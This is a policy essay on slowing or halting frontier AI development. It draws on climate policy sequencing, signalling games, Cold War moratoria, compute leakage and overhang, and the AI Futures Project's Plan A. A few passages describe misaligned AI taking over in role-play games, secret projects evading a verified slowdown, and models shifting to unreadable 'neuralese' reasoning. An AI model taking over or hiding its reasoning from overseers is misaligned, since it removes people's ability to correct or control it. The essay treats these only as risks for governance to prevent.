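Germany and California had both aimed for 20% renewable electricity by 2020. Germany later raised its target to at least 80% by 2050, and California raised its target to 50% by 2030.

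The evidence that the mild policies caused the strict ones is weaker. Meckling's count includes only places that ended up with a carbon price, so it can't show how many places subsidised renewables and went no further. Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters*, found such sequences consistently among the G20 and 18 other large emitters. But a government that cares about the climate may adopt the easier policy first and the stricter one later without the first causing the second.

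Luo, Victor and colleagues simulated US policy in *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization* and found that starting with subsidies doesn't make the penalties needed later much smaller. Clark reports in *How Climate Policies that Incentivize and Penalize Can Drive the Clean Energy Transition* that withdrawing or delaying the subsidies also made later emissions cuts more expensive.

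A coalition built by the first policy can also oppose the next one. Pahle and colleagues call this a "bad lock-in". They mention anecdotal evidence that Germany's renewables industry resisted stricter carbon pricing because it would replace the industry's subsidies. They also report the argument that the natural gas industry, whose fuel has helped cut North American emissions, could lobby against further cuts. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner (2017), in *Policy Sequencing toward Decarbonization*, likewise warn of lock-in and of companies capturing excessive profits.

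The United States may have begun a sequence of steps toward stricter AI regulation without planning to. The June executive order ruled out mandatory licensing, but NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order's government benchmark for when a model has become dangerous provides the basis for a mandatory system. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider giving presidents a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review. That would be a step toward the legal powers a halt needs.

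Barnett argues that slowing AI requires largely the same infrastructure as halting it, but he is referring to infrastructure for governments to monitor training, and a benchmark for finished models doesn't require such monitoring.

### Looking for a solar industry

Solar companies were useful allies against coal because they stood to sell more when coal plants closed. Few companies or governments could play the same role in a campaign for an AI halt, because few would do better under a halt than under supervised development.

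Auditors are the most obvious group with a stake in regulated development, because the Accord's signatories have to hire them by 31 December. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposed a much larger industry, in which licensed private regulators compete for business and keep their licences by achieving outcomes that the government sets. Auditors of frontier development may make it safer, but they would lose most of their work in a halt. Rosenbacke and colleagues want outside checkers whom the companies neither pay nor control, which would weaken the checkers' interest in continued development but not remove it.

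Companies that make chip sensors, network taps or tamper-evident cameras would have a stake in a halt, because it would require their equipment at every large group of chips for as long as it lasted. Tests of finished models require none of this equipment. The industry barely exists, but a partial measure that required monitoring hardware could create its first market, much as guaranteed prices did for solar power.

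Safety institutes would probably be divided. A halt would give them time for research, but much of their influence comes from testing new models.

Threatened professions already have powerful lobbies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central regulator, names lawyers, health care, education and the media among the interests that AI challenges. But many of these groups mainly need limits on how people use AI. A rule that only doctors may prescribe medicine, for example, protects doctors without slowing AI training. These groups also have limited political support so far, though visible job losses could change that. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of 33 parliaments, found that most parties want to enable AI adoption, while a smaller group centred on the radical left wants to temper it.

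The AI industry might split over a halt. *The Decarbonization Bargain* describes how carbon-intensive industries that could decarbonise joined green groups in demanding public spending. The AI companies best able to live with a halt are probably those that run existing models for customers, including cloud providers. Chip makers would find it much harder. But the industries that joined the green groups were asking for money, so governments might have to compensate cloud providers too.

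### Companies that ask for limits

Some frontier companies that might be expected to profit from acceleration now ask for pacing. One explanation is that they expect to profit from pacing as well. According to Fudan University's note, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion in late May, filed confidentially to go public on 1 June, called for a global pause mechanism on 4 June and released two new models on 9 June.

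The note also lists accusations that Anthropic was acting out of self-interest. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic wanted rules that would suppress cheaper open-source models. Sam Altman of OpenAI had earlier accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". Holger Mueller, a technology analyst, asked whether the company wanted to freeze the competition or slow its rivals down.

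Goldstein argues in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that the warning is right and that Anthropic has, if anything, understated the danger. This doesn't settle what Anthropic's motive is. Rosenbacke and colleagues assume the companies are sincere. A company that can't slow its rivals might well keep racing while asking for a collective slowdown, whether or not it is sincere.

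Altman's later behaviour is more informative because he had little reason to help a rival sell shares. In September he agreed with Amodei's call to slow down and matched his commitment to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. However, OpenAI and Anthropic do share an interest in keeping newcomers out.

The timing of Anthropic's offer to stop is weak evidence of a financial motive. The company went public in November, so almost anything it said about risk in 2026 came shortly before a share sale. Offering to stop is also unlikely to attract investors who are paying for growth, unless they are confident that nobody will accept the offer.

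Knowing which rules would benefit companies is more useful for predicting what they would do after a partial measure than knowing their motives. If Mueller's first suspicion is correct, a leading company that could keep selling its existing models might even accept a halt, since it would preserve its lead. It would have more reason to fight a compute cap that let rivals catch up.

### Signs of entrenchment and of capacity building

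Pahle and colleagues suggest looking beyond a policy's immediate results, to the institutions it builds and the relative resources of competing interest groups. For AI, an observer could watch these signs:

| What to watch | Sign of entrenchment | Sign of capacity building | United States, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to stop | Officials only delay releases | Officials have stopped a training run or rehearsed doing so | Two known delays, of 19 and 12 days |
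| Legal basis | Informal pressure | A statute with court review | Export controls and voluntary commitments |
| What officials examine | Finished models | Training runs and chips as well | Mainly finished models |
| Standards | Secret | Published, so that other governments can reuse them | Secret |
| Who pays outside auditors | The companies they audit | Public funds, or a compulsory levy | The companies |
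| Military chips | Exempt from any register | Included under agreed procedures | No register |
| Money on each side | Investment far outgrows spending on verification | Verification becomes an industry with its own lobby | $895 billion in commitments at Anthropic alone |

The US arrangements are building little of the capacity a halt would need, but they have also given the companies few privileges to defend. That could change if Congress or the administration turns the Accord into law. The White House was considering this in September, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

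A low number of refusals can mislead, because companies may fix problems before they apply. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore put more weight on how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. A regulator could publish that number without revealing anything about the models.

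## Unilateral moratoria: signals to rivals and shifts of development abroad

A country that slows its own AI development gives rival governments evidence about its intentions and a chance to catch up. The evidence could bring a global halt closer, because a government that trusts its rival to hold back has less reason to race. But if rivals catch up or development moves abroad, the country would have less to offer in a negotiation, which could make a halt harder to reach.

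### What makes a signal believable

Any government can say it wants to restrain AI, whether or not it means it. A costly signal is an act that shows a state's intentions because a state with other intentions would not do it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways to send one. A leader can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next, or tie hands, by making a public commitment that voters will punish the leader for breaking. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying hands, although this carries a greater risk of war. A moratorium does some of both. The country loses income and progress while the moratorium lasts, and if it is a statute, legislators have to repeal it in public.

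Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that you would truly restrain yourself. It also thinks that 60% of sincere states in your position would adopt a moratorium, but only 5% of insincere ones. If you adopt one, the rival should revise its estimate by Bayes' rule:

P(sincere, given the moratorium) = (0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.12 ÷ 0.16 = 75%

Now suppose you only issue a statement, which 90% of sincere states and 70% of insincere ones would do. The same calculation puts the probability that you are sincere at 0.18 ÷ 0.74, or about 24%, only slightly above the 20% before the statement.

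How much a measure changes the rival's estimate depends on the ratio between the two percentages (12 for the moratorium, about 1.3 for the statement), and an expensive measure can have a low ratio. A freeze on data center construction costs a great deal, but a government might adopt it just to please voters angry about electricity bills. If 40% of insincere states would do that, the freeze raises the rival's estimate only to 27%. A ban on larger training runs is harder to attribute to other motives.

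*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes two problems with costly signals about AI. The paper is about a US promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, but both problems also apply to a moratorium. First, AI may shift power so much that a country's behaviour today is a poor guide to its behaviour afterwards. An aggressive government might make large sacrifices now if it expected to dominate later. Second, intentions can change, although the standard models treat them as fixed. Beijing could take a moratorium as evidence of the intentions of the president who signed it, but the next president's may differ. If there is a 40% chance that the next president will abandon restraint, the 75% in the example falls to 45%.

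### How large the first step should be

The political scientist Andrew Kydd has the most developed theory of how distrustful states can reassure each other. Kydd (2000) found that reassurance is possible if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. His 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* develops this into a two-round game in which both states choose at the same time, in each round, whether to cooperate. A benign state prefers mutual cooperation, while a hostile state prefers to exploit a partner that cooperates. Neither state knows which kind it faces.

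If the first round matters very little, a hostile state will cooperate in it too, and wait for the second. If it matters too much, even a benign state won't risk cooperating. Between these extremes only benign states cooperate, so cooperation shows that a state is benign.

The range can be worked out from the payoffs in Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, who tested the game in a laboratory. A benign player earned $1 for mutual cooperation, $0.67 for exploiting a partner, $0.33 if both defected and nothing if exploited. For a hostile player the first two amounts were reversed. Let t be the chance that the other player is benign, and α the stakes of the first round as a fraction of the second. For t below one half:

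- hostile players defect in the first round if α is above 2t
- benign players cooperate in it if α is below 2t ÷ (1 − 2t).

If t is 20%, the stakes of the first step must be between 40% and 67% of the stakes of the final one. A country's pledge not to build something it couldn't build for years anyway falls far below that range. A complete and lasting stop by the leading country while its rival keeps training is probably above it. A six-month ban on the largest training runs might fall inside it, though nobody can measure the stakes this precisely.

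In the laboratory, 321 people, almost all undergraduates, played the game repeatedly for money. Pairs of benign players cooperated most at intermediate stakes, as Kydd predicted, but much less often than he predicted. When each player had only a one-in-three chance of being benign, 60% to 80% of these pairs ended in conflict even at intermediate stakes. Yoder and Haynes had set up most versions of the game to favour cooperation, and the players knew the exact odds they faced. Governments have neither advantage, although they do have advisers and more time to decide.

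An older strategy relies on many steps instead of one well-chosen step. In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed "graduated and reciprocated" initiatives to reverse the arms race. The rules, which Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) reprints, come to this:

1. Adjust the risk of each step to how much the other side has reciprocated.
2. Vary the steps, in both subject and place.
3. Don't let the other side predict them.
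4. Take only steps that sincerely aim to reduce tension.
5. Announce each step in advance as part of a deliberate policy, and invite a response.
6. Keep going for a considerable time, even without a response.

The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) explains that each unilateral step should be small enough to reverse without endangering the country, but too large for the other side to dismiss. A government that tried this with AI might first publish the compute used in its largest training runs, then invite Chinese engineers to inspect one data center, then suspend the largest runs for six months and offer to extend the suspension if China did the same.

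Bidgood, who thinks the strategy could revive nuclear diplomacy, cites the scholar Nicholas Wheeler's objection that nothing in it ensures that a state that behaved well when little was at stake will do so when it has more to gain from cheating. The low-stakes first round in Kydd's game raises the same problem, which is more serious if AI makes the last step worth far more than the earlier ones.

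### How sure a state has to be

Carlsmith compares the choice between restraint and racing to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters do best by catching a stag together but will each chase a hare if they expect the others to leave. In his example, described earlier, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does and 10% if neither rushes. He doesn't say how likely it has to be that the rival will hold back before you should too. That requires values for the outcomes and some assumptions:

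- Extinction is worth 0, survival under your lead 1, survival under the rival's lead R, and survival in a shared world S.
- If you race, you build superintelligence first, whatever the rival does.
- Each side chooses once and can't change its mind.

Racing is then worth 0.5. Restraint is worth 0.9 × S if the rival reciprocates, and 0.4 × R if it doesn't. If q is the chance that it reciprocates, restraint is better when

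0.9 × S × q + 0.4 × R × (1 − q) > 0.5, or q > (0.5 − 0.4R) ÷ (0.9S − 0.4R)

A government that dislikes its rival might put R at 0.3 and S at 0.65. It would need to be about 82% sure of reciprocity. With R at 0.6 and S at 0.8, about 54% would do. The thresholds fall if the assumptions are less favourable to racing:

| Assumption | R = 0.3, S = 0.65 | R = 0.6, S = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 82% | 54% |
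| If both race, you build first only 70% of the time | 76% | 45% |
| If the rival races, you notice, rejoin the race and have an even chance of building first | 69% | 37% |
| Building first carries an 80% risk for you and 85% for the rival | 29% | 17% |

The third row is a good argument for a moratorium that a government can lift quickly if it detects cheating, and for spending money on detection. The last row shows how much depends on a government's beliefs about the danger. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, makes the same point in summarising a 2026 game theory paper. A missile threatens mainly the enemy, but an uncontrolled superintelligence also threatens whoever built it, so a selfish state can prefer a moratorium if it fears losing control enough. Judging by how much the major powers invest in AI, they don't yet fear it enough to prefer one.

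The rival has to make the same calculation about you. If its values mirror yours, a moratorium that raises its trust in you from 20% to 75% would persuade it if it needs 54% trust, but not if it needs 82%. The statement raises trust only to 24%, so it would fail in both cases. A rival that fears living under your lead can therefore remain unpersuaded by even a very credible signal.

### What happened when states went first

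On 10 June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". He did not tell the Pentagon or the State Department about the speech until the last moment, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy’s “Strategy of Peace” Speech*. Russia Matters reports that Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full and that the Soviet Union also stopped testing, without a formal announcement. Five days after the speech, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. The two countries agreed on a hotline within ten days of the speech and on a partial test ban, which still allowed underground tests, within seven weeks. In a conversation recorded in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Khrushchev called the speech the best by any president since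 Roosevelt.

The United States gave up little by making the pledge. It had not tested in the atmosphere since November 1962, it could resume if the Soviet Union did, and other countries could detect such tests from abroad. The Cuban missile crisis had also recently given both leaders a strong reason to negotiate. So the case shows that a conditional step that gives up little can start a rapid exchange when both sides already want one, but it is weaker evidence of what a step that gives up more can do on its own.

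The exchange is also an imperfect test of Osgood's strategy. Kennedy's papers list copies of the book, and the Belfer Center article says he knew it. But his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said that he had not heard of the strategy himself until much later and that Kennedy had planned nothing beyond the speech. The exchange had slowed by autumn. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly, attributed this partly to West German objections and the approaching US election. He also noted that the Soviet Union had begun to offer steps of its own, which the United States had to match if it wanted to keep the new mood. A government that makes the first move on AI may likewise have to respond to unwelcome offers.

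President Nixon went further in November 1969, when he ended the US programme for offensive biological weapons without asking for anything in return. The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. Moscow at first opposed a British proposal for a treaty banning such weapons, then changed its position in 1971 and signed in April 1972. But according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the Soviet leadership had approved a massive secret expansion of its own programme at the end of 1971. The programme grew to 40 or 50 facilities, some of which could have begun making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. The director of one facility defected in 1989, but Russia did not admit that the programme had existed until 1992.

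The American and Soviet negotiators had removed on-site verification and a ban on research from the British draft. Without inspections, the Soviet Union could reciprocate on paper and secretly do the opposite. It also could not easily check whether the US had stopped. Until mid-1971 the FBI and the US Army undermined the signal sent by the American halt, using a double agent to feed Moscow false reports that the US programme was continuing. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that a history by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas suggests these reports may have led the Soviets to expand their work on anthrax. Two years later Leitenberg concluded, from interviews with former officials, that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both could be true, since a government already determined to cheat might still choose its weapons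 according to what it thought its enemy had.

Mikhail Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear tests had the best monitoring of the three cases and the least reciprocity. It began on 6 August 1985, and he extended it several times. The Reagan administration refused to join, saying that a moratorium was not in the security interests of the United States or its allies (Los Angeles Times, *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*, 1986). Analysts at the US government's foreign broadcast service, FBIS (1986), saw the August 1986 extension as a public relations campaign aimed mainly at Reagan's critics in the West. A hostile state has as much reason as a benign one to run such a campaign.

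The monitoring was harder to dismiss. In October 1985 the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov told an American colleague that Moscow would let foreigners place seismometers around its main test site. Cochran, who helped to run the project, calls this reversal astonishing. An American environmental group raised $1 million from foundations, and by July 1986 university seismologists had installed about a dozen devices in Kazakhstan (Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986)). The first recordings showed earthquakes but no tests (*Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021)).

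The United States kept testing. After an American explosion in February 1987, Gorbachev said that he was no longer bound by the moratorium, and Soviet officials told the American scientists to switch off their equipment for at least three days, according to NZPA-AP's *Soviets to resume N-testing*. By September the Soviet Union had carried out 16 tests since the moratorium. That month the two governments agreed to open full-scale talks by 1 December on ending tests, and both said that effective verification would be essential (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stage 16th Underground Nuclear Test Since Moratorium*). The 18-month moratorium had not stopped any known American test, but it had provided a working example of inspection on a rival's territory.

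In these cases, the rival's response seems to have depended more on how much it still wanted the restricted activity than on how much the first country gave up. The Soviet Union could accept limits on atmospheric tests because it could still test underground. Reagan's government wanted to keep testing, and the Soviet leadership wanted biological weapons.

### Where the development goes

The other effect of a moratorium is leakage, the part of a national reduction that growth elsewhere offsets. As a rate:

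leakage = growth abroad caused by the measure ÷ reduction at home

If a moratorium removes 100,000 chips from US data centers and leads other countries to install an extra 30,000, leakage is 30%. The rate can also be negative, if the moratorium slows development abroad as well. Most economic models of climate policy in one group of countries put leakage somewhere between 5% and 20%. There is no comparable estimate for AI, and the main channels suggest that the rate could be far higher or lower:

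- Chips. Advanced chip factories can't expand quickly, and demand exceeds supply. If American companies stopped buying, foreign buyers with enough electricity could take most of those chips. Leakage of new hardware could approach 100%.
- Capital. Investors could pay for data centers in Europe or the Gulf states instead.
- Staff. Researchers could take jobs abroad, along with methods that their employers had kept secret.
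- Models. Foreign developers copy American systems and build on open models, whose weights anyone can download. A moratorium would give them less to copy.

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, think the last of these channels is very important, because progress by the leader also speeds up its rivals. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. It kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Chinese companies also use distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic has documented more than 16 million exchanges with its models made for this purpose through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

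If this is right, a US moratorium would slow China too, but mainly after Chinese developers had caught up with what American companies had already shown to be possible. Some people who want an international agreement oppose a US pause because they expect it to shrink the US lead, leaving both countries less room for caution when AI systems are more dangerous.

A country that freezes its own compute can slow global growth and still lose its lead, even if no development moves abroad. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in the large AI clusters it tracked, and China about 15%. Its data covered only a minority of the world's AI compute, and the shares may have changed since. Suppose these shares hold worldwide, today's total is 100 units, and every country's stock doubles each year. The total would normally reach 200 after one year. If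 the United States froze its stock and none of its planned growth moved abroad, the total would reach only 125, but China would overtake the United States after about 2.3 years.

If American companies instead moved all their planned construction to the Gulf, leakage would be 100% and the world total would not fall, but American companies would still lead. This second case should worry someone who wants fewer dangerous systems, while someone who fears Chinese dominance should worry about the first.

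Epoch AI found in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier in capabilities by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. If American progress stopped and China's continued at its usual pace, China would catch up in about seven months. If China slowed to 60% of that pace because it had less to copy, catching up would take about a year, which is also what the AI Futures Project estimates. A country can slow down by less than its lead and stay ahead, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". With a seven-month lead, the United States could delay by four months and still be three months ahead. It could do this without anyone's cooperation, but four months isn't much time for safety research, and it can use up its lead only once.

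### Why restraint can weaken a later bargain

Even a moratorium that reduces total AI development worldwide may make a global halt harder to negotiate. The economist Michael Hoel showed this for pollution in 1991. In his model, when one of two countries cuts its emissions unilaterally, the other may pollute more, but the total still falls. If the countries then negotiate, the result can be worse than if the first had waited. The unilateral cut has already given the other country part of what it wanted, so it has less to lose if the talks fail and less reason to make concessions.

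In a version for AI with invented numbers, a joint halt would give a rival 10 units of safety and set back its progress by 5 units, a net gain of 5. The rival accepts if the alternative is an unrestricted race, worth 0. But if the United States adopts a permanent moratorium first, the rival gets 6 units of safety without giving up any progress. Joining would still be worth only 5, so it declines.

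Export controls can change the rival's decision. If the United States also withholds chips from any country without similar limits, and this lowers the rival's payoff from staying out from 6 units to 3, the rival joins. The export ban in the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill works this way. It would probably influence Britain or the Gulf states more than China, which already buys few American chips. If the ban lowered China's payoff from staying out by only half a unit, to 5.5, China would still decline.

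Export controls also stop chip sales from shifting AI development abroad, at least for a while. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* argues that earlier controls merely moved capability, because the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was producing advanced 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone within a year. Making phone chips is weak evidence that China can produce the hundreds of thousands of processors that frontier training needs, but controls do give China a reason to build its own industry. They can also make a moratorium look less like restraint, because a government that only wanted to hold China back would restrict exports too.

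Another remedy is to make the moratorium conditional, as Kennedy did. If the United States will resume development unless China joins by a certain date, China can't count on being safer without pausing itself, and without a deal the race resumes. But a moratorium that is easy to end doesn't bind the country that declares it, so it is a weaker signal. Hoel's model leaves signals out, because each country in it already knows what the other wants. His result is therefore most worrying when two governments understand each other well, and less so when distrust is the main obstacle to a deal.

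### How China might respond

The United States has never adopted a moratorium on frontier AI, so the evidence on China's response is indirect. The United States was not offering any restriction when China dismissed pacing as a "Cold War tactic," so the dismissal could reflect either a refusal ever to reciprocate or simple disbelief in what American companies said. Encouraging statements are weak evidence too. In January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum that nobody can press the accelerator with confidence without working brakes, but his remark did not commit China to anything.

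The two governments' agreements in 2026, on dialogue, incident warnings and human involvement in military decisions, are slightly better evidence. The Australian Institute of International Affairs article, which is sceptical about a pause, recommends crisis channels and human control of lethal force because each state benefits from them whatever its rival does. It suggests that keeping such agreements could build a record that leads to deeper cooperation. That could happen, but because China benefits from these agreements whatever its rival does, they are little evidence of whether it would give up something it values.

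The evidence is mixed on whether China is racing to build frontier AI. A reader's comment under *The Selfish Moratorium* argues that the race is mostly an American idea, and that China is more interested in spreading cheap models and putting AI into factories. A government plan of August 2025 that set targets for AI adoption across the economy fits this view. If the view is correct, a limit on frontier training would hurt China less than Americans assume, although a cap on all large chip clusters would still hurt it. But the Chinese companies that copy American models on an industrial scale do seem to care about the frontier. China is also developing its own AI chips, but it would have reason to do that for economic security alone, so its chip development doesn't show how it would respond to a halt.

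China's response to an American pause also depends on how its officials view American companies. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of US state power. A moratorium that stopped private companies but exempted the Pentagon would probably not impress Chinese officials, and neither would a voluntary pause by one company if they assumed the government had taken over its work.

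China also has little reason to accept a joint freeze while it is behind, because the freeze would make the American lead permanent. A US moratorium would remove that objection as China caught up, but by then American politicians might well be demanding that the moratorium end. There may be no point at which the gap is small enough for Beijing to accept a deal and still large enough for Washington to accept one.

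This record gives little reason to be 82% sure that China would match a US moratorium, and even 54% looks hard to defend. A moratorium that the United States could lift if it detected a violation would require less confidence, between 37% and 69% in the earlier table. China could raise that confidence with a costly signal of its own, such as letting American engineers count the chips in one large data center or delaying a finished model at a commercial loss. The United States could ask for such a step when it announced a moratorium, and China's response would be better evidence of whether it would match than another year of statements.

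## What builds up while a slowdown lasts

A slowdown may end even if rivals reciprocate, and what follows depends on what has built up in the meantime. A measure that limits one input to AI development usually lets others grow. Unused chips, algorithms and money form an overhang, which lets progress jump once the limit ends. They can also make a later halt harder to verify, because inspectors have more chips to track or because better algorithms let a secret project use fewer chips.

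### What each limit lets grow

Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year, and the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year, as in earlier examples. After three years there are 8 times as many chips, and better algorithms let each one do work that took 27 before, so there is 216 times as much effective compute. The table shows what would happen to this growth if every country adopted a limit and dropped it after three years.

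| Limit | Growth that developers can use meanwhile | Further jump when the limit ends |
|---|---|---|
| None | 216 times | None |
| Freeze on data center construction and upgrades | 27 times, from algorithms | Little until companies build new sites |
| Cap on the size of training runs | 27 times in the largest run, from algorithms | 8 times, from chips |
| Ban on more dangerous software | 8 times, from chips | Up to 27 times, from unused methods |

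Only the construction freeze reduces the total. It would probably also slow progress on algorithms, since researchers need chips to test new methods. A commenter in *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* still worries that dangerous systems could arrive quickly once compute returned. That could happen, but companies would first have to build the data centers, which would give governments some warning unless the companies had stockpiled chips.

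The freeze has a different weakness because a job that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,700 after three years. Enforcing a halt that began then would mean finding much smaller sites.

Under a cap on training runs, companies would keep buying chips to serve customers, and could use them for training if the cap failed. The growing number of chips would also make it harder for inspectors to rule out a hidden cluster. To rule out one of 100,000 chips today, they have to account for 99.5% of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips. With eight times as many chips, they would have to account for 99.94%.

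A ban on dangerous software could leave the largest overhang, because the number of chips keeps growing while researchers learn about methods that nobody is allowed to use. The best-known plan for an international slowdown takes roughly this approach.

### Plan A and Plan S

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. It is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to what Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the authors as calling a "verified slowdown". In its announcement, the AI Futures Project describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, roughly as follows:

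1. In 2029 the two governments agree to locate nearly all AI chips and put them in data centers that both can inspect. AI development stops for about six months.
2. Companies then resume under a ceiling on capabilities, which both governments raise together. Most progress comes from adding chips. Developers have to publish their research methods, and regulators forbid those they consider too dangerous.
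3. In the mid-2030s development pauses at AI that matches top human experts. Huge numbers of these systems work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend.
4. Around 2040, if that work has succeeded, developers go on to superintelligence. If not, the pause can continue.

This pace is slow only compared with a race. The economy roughly doubles every year in the 2030s, and most Americans lose their jobs and live on a dividend from AI.

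In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo explains why the plan he co-wrote keeps adding compute. Governments can count chips and switch them off, but nobody can undo the discovery of an algorithm. Spare compute also lets developers use safer designs that are less efficient. Many current models reason in words that people can read, while future ones may reason in strings of numbers, known as "neuralese", because it takes less compute. If the readable design needs ten times as much compute, developers with ten times as many chips can still use it.

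Plan S, sketched alongside Plan A, would shut down frontier development, which is very close to a global halt. Kokotajlo objects mainly that the shutdown would not last and that the race would then resume at full speed. He also fears that a secret project could eventually overtake the halted open projects, whereas under Plan A those projects can keep advancing just fast enough to stay ahead. But he says he might switch to something like Plan S if he became convinced that such agreements could hold for decades.

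Some people who want a halt see Plan A as a way to get one. Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who doubts that the plan would work as written but thinks it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to adopt Plan S. That would require the leaders to recognise a warning, but Soares expects that people working with AI on alignment would probably convince themselves of wrong answers and carry on.

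A commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed a version of Plan S that would leave almost no overhang of chips. Governments would destroy much of the existing stock, the chip factories and their equipment, and disperse the engineers. The commenter guessed that rebuilding all this and training frontier models again would take 10 to 20 years, so if the agreement broke down, there would be time to negotiate another. One of Plan A's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that 100,000 hidden chips would give their owner a much greater advantage if the rest had been destroyed. The commenter answered that chips mostly fail after about five years, and that an AI in a basement could do less harm without a robot economy to take over.

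### How long a deal might last

The authors of Plan A have put numbers on several of these risks:

- They give an international slowdown about a 50% chance of breaking down or degrading significantly within ten years.
- They think a competent secret project run by China could divert roughly 0.5% of the world's compute.
- One author puts the chance that a secret project overtakes the deal, or is on course to, at around 20%.
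- The same author puts the chance of a great future at 95% after ten years of a well-run Plan A, 50% after ten years of a crude slowdown and 20% with no slowdown.

These are judgements, and nobody has data that could confirm them. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports the first as roughly 48%, which looks more precise than any such forecast can be.

If the annual risk of breakdown were constant, a 50% risk over ten years would mean about 7% a year. The chance of losing the agreement would be 19% within three years and 75% within twenty. Past arms control agreements have varied in how long they lasted. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) notes that START and its successor limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

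The estimate for a secret project is about 100,000 of today's chips, the size of the cluster in the earlier training-run example. According to Astral Codex Ten, the plan estimates that 98.5% of all chips would be traced and that a project with the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation speeds up work on the next. Koopmanschap and Barten put untraced chips at about 5% of the total, which would allow a larger and faster project.

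The 95% applies only if the plan works for ten years. If an attempt has a 50% chance of working that long, and a breakdown leaves the world no worse off than not trying, the chance of a great future is 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 20%, or 57.5%. That is nearly three times the 20% chance with no slowdown. If a breakdown is worse than not trying, the chance would be lower than 57.5%.

The author uses "crude slowdown" to mean harsh worldwide compute caps with no exceptions for safety research, because regulators can't distinguish safety research from other research. The author thinks this would probably be better than nothing but might not be, since it could use up political support and leave more chips in the world for a later race.

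The project has also tried out such a policy in role-playing games. In one game Kokotajlo describes, governments kept cutting the compute available for AI development without seeing what companies did with the rest. After a couple of years they had learned little about alignment. A new administration removed the limits, companies raced to superintelligence, and misaligned AI took over. He recalls this happening about twice in the ten or so games that started from a Plan A agreement. Such games can show how a policy might fail, but they are poor evidence of how often it would.

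### The dry tinder calculation

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with dry wood. Under Plan A, an agreement stops companies just before an intelligence explosion in about 2030, but compute then grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040.

Davidson takes from the AI Futures Project an estimate that each tenfold rise in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Two tenfold rises make 100-fold growth, and four make 10,000-fold growth, so:

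Breakdown in 2033: 5² = 25 times faster

Breakdown in 2040: 5⁴ = 625, or about 600 times faster

An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. These times depend heavily on each tenfold rise making the explosion five times faster. If each rise only doubled the speed, the explosion would still take three months in 2033 and about three weeks in 2040.

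The same formula gives a rough figure for a cap on training runs. If the cap held developers just short of an explosion for three years while the stock of chips grew eightfold, the explosion after its repeal would be about 4.3 times faster, taking 12 weeks instead of a year. A limit that takes effect long before AI can automate research would speed up the explosion less, because chips would have accumulated before that point anyway.

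Under Plan A, companies can study new algorithms but have to publish them, and governments decide which are too dangerous to use. A government that broke the agreement could adopt all the banned algorithms at once, which would make the jump larger. The number of companies and countries with enough chips and knowledge for an intelligence explosion would also grow during the 2030s.

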